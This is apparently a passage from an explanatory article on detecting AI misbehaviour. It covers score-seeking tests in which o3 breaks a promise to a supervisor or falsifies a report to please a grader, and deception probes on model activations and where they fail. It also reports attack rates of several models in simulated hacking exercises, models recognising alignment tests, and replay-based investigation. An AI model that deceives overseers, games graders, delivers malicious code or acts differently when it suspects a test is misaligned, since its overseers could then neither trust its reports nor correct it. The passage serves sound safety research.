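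Each copy then faced a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often snapshots of o3 broke the promise when saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion |
|---|---|---|
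| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot followed the grader. A model loyal to the leaders would have broken more promises in the right-hand column, and one with a fixed tendency to deceive would have had similar figures in both columns. The model also followed the grader in a second test, which pressured it to falsify a report.

Reversing both preferences was essential. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about only one party's preference at a time, and the models often inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please the user.

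They also checked the method against known answers, which is rarely possible with human intent. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and the method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. When they reversed the grader's supposed preference between two coding styles, the model's use of the favoured style changed by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 before that training.

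The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The test is evidence of score-seeking, but it can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model with a harmful hidden goal, for example, might please its grader to avoid being retrained.

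### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's activations might reveal deception that its words and actions hide. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They tested it on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

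Those are strong results, but if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the responses flagged by a probe with a 95% true-positive rate would be deceptive. The chat responses were also unrelated to deception, which made them easy to distinguish from deceptive ones. A model helping someone write a play about a liar might set off the probe much more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

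Later tests showed that lie detectors don't always generalise. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues tried several methods on different kinds of lie told by four open models. The methods consistently missed some kinds, especially when the transcript alone could not show whether the model had lied. Reading activations would be most useful in those cases.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader during training. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting the behaviour, not just correlated with it. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that read activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

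Even a perfect lie detector might not have caught Mythos 5. Summerfield and colleagues point out that deception requires privately representing the facts accurately. If the model's biased reasoning had led it to represent the maintainer as simulated, there may have been no lie to detect. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that some of the company's monitors already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

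### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each, to find out whether the July attack was an isolated case. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
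|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but their stated reasons suggest different futures. If the obstacles disappeared, GPT-5.5 might attack.

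Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' better behaviour could come from better training or from recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. Models may also suspect a test more often than their written reasoning shows. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

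Suppose a dangerous model attacks in 60% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of the tests it recognises, while a safe model never attacks. If the dangerous model recognises 2% of tests, ten independent runs without an attack multiply the odds that a model is safe by about 7,000. If it recognises 90%, the same ten runs less than double those odds.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested for score-seeking. Højmark and colleagues show a hand-picked example in which a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. It made the same choice a loyal model would, but its motive was the score-seeking that the test was meant to expose.

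A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation does much less to excuse bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Models also suspect simulations when there are none. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation would therefore sometimes do so in real work.

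### Why a model is easier to investigate than a person

Investigators can restart an AI model from an earlier moment and change one fact, which they cannot do with a human suspect. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from the same moment 250 times, including the replays with the explicit prohibition. A company could use replays as the second stage that airport screening and the polygraph lacked, if it changed something relevant between runs. For example, it could remove the legitimate reason for a flagged action and see whether the agent still takes that action.

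All copies of a model share the same learned parameters, so a fault confirmed in one copy of Mythos 5 is evidence about every other copy in similar circumstances, whereas one employee's theft reveals little about their colleagues. Investigators can therefore combine results from many runs to study one model, instead of searching for a few dangerous individuals among millions. But any fault they miss is also present in every copy. The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that the evidence also carries over poorly to new versions.

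Replays are informative only if the model responds to them as it would to the original situation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because the model suspected it was in a simulation too often for them to trust the results.
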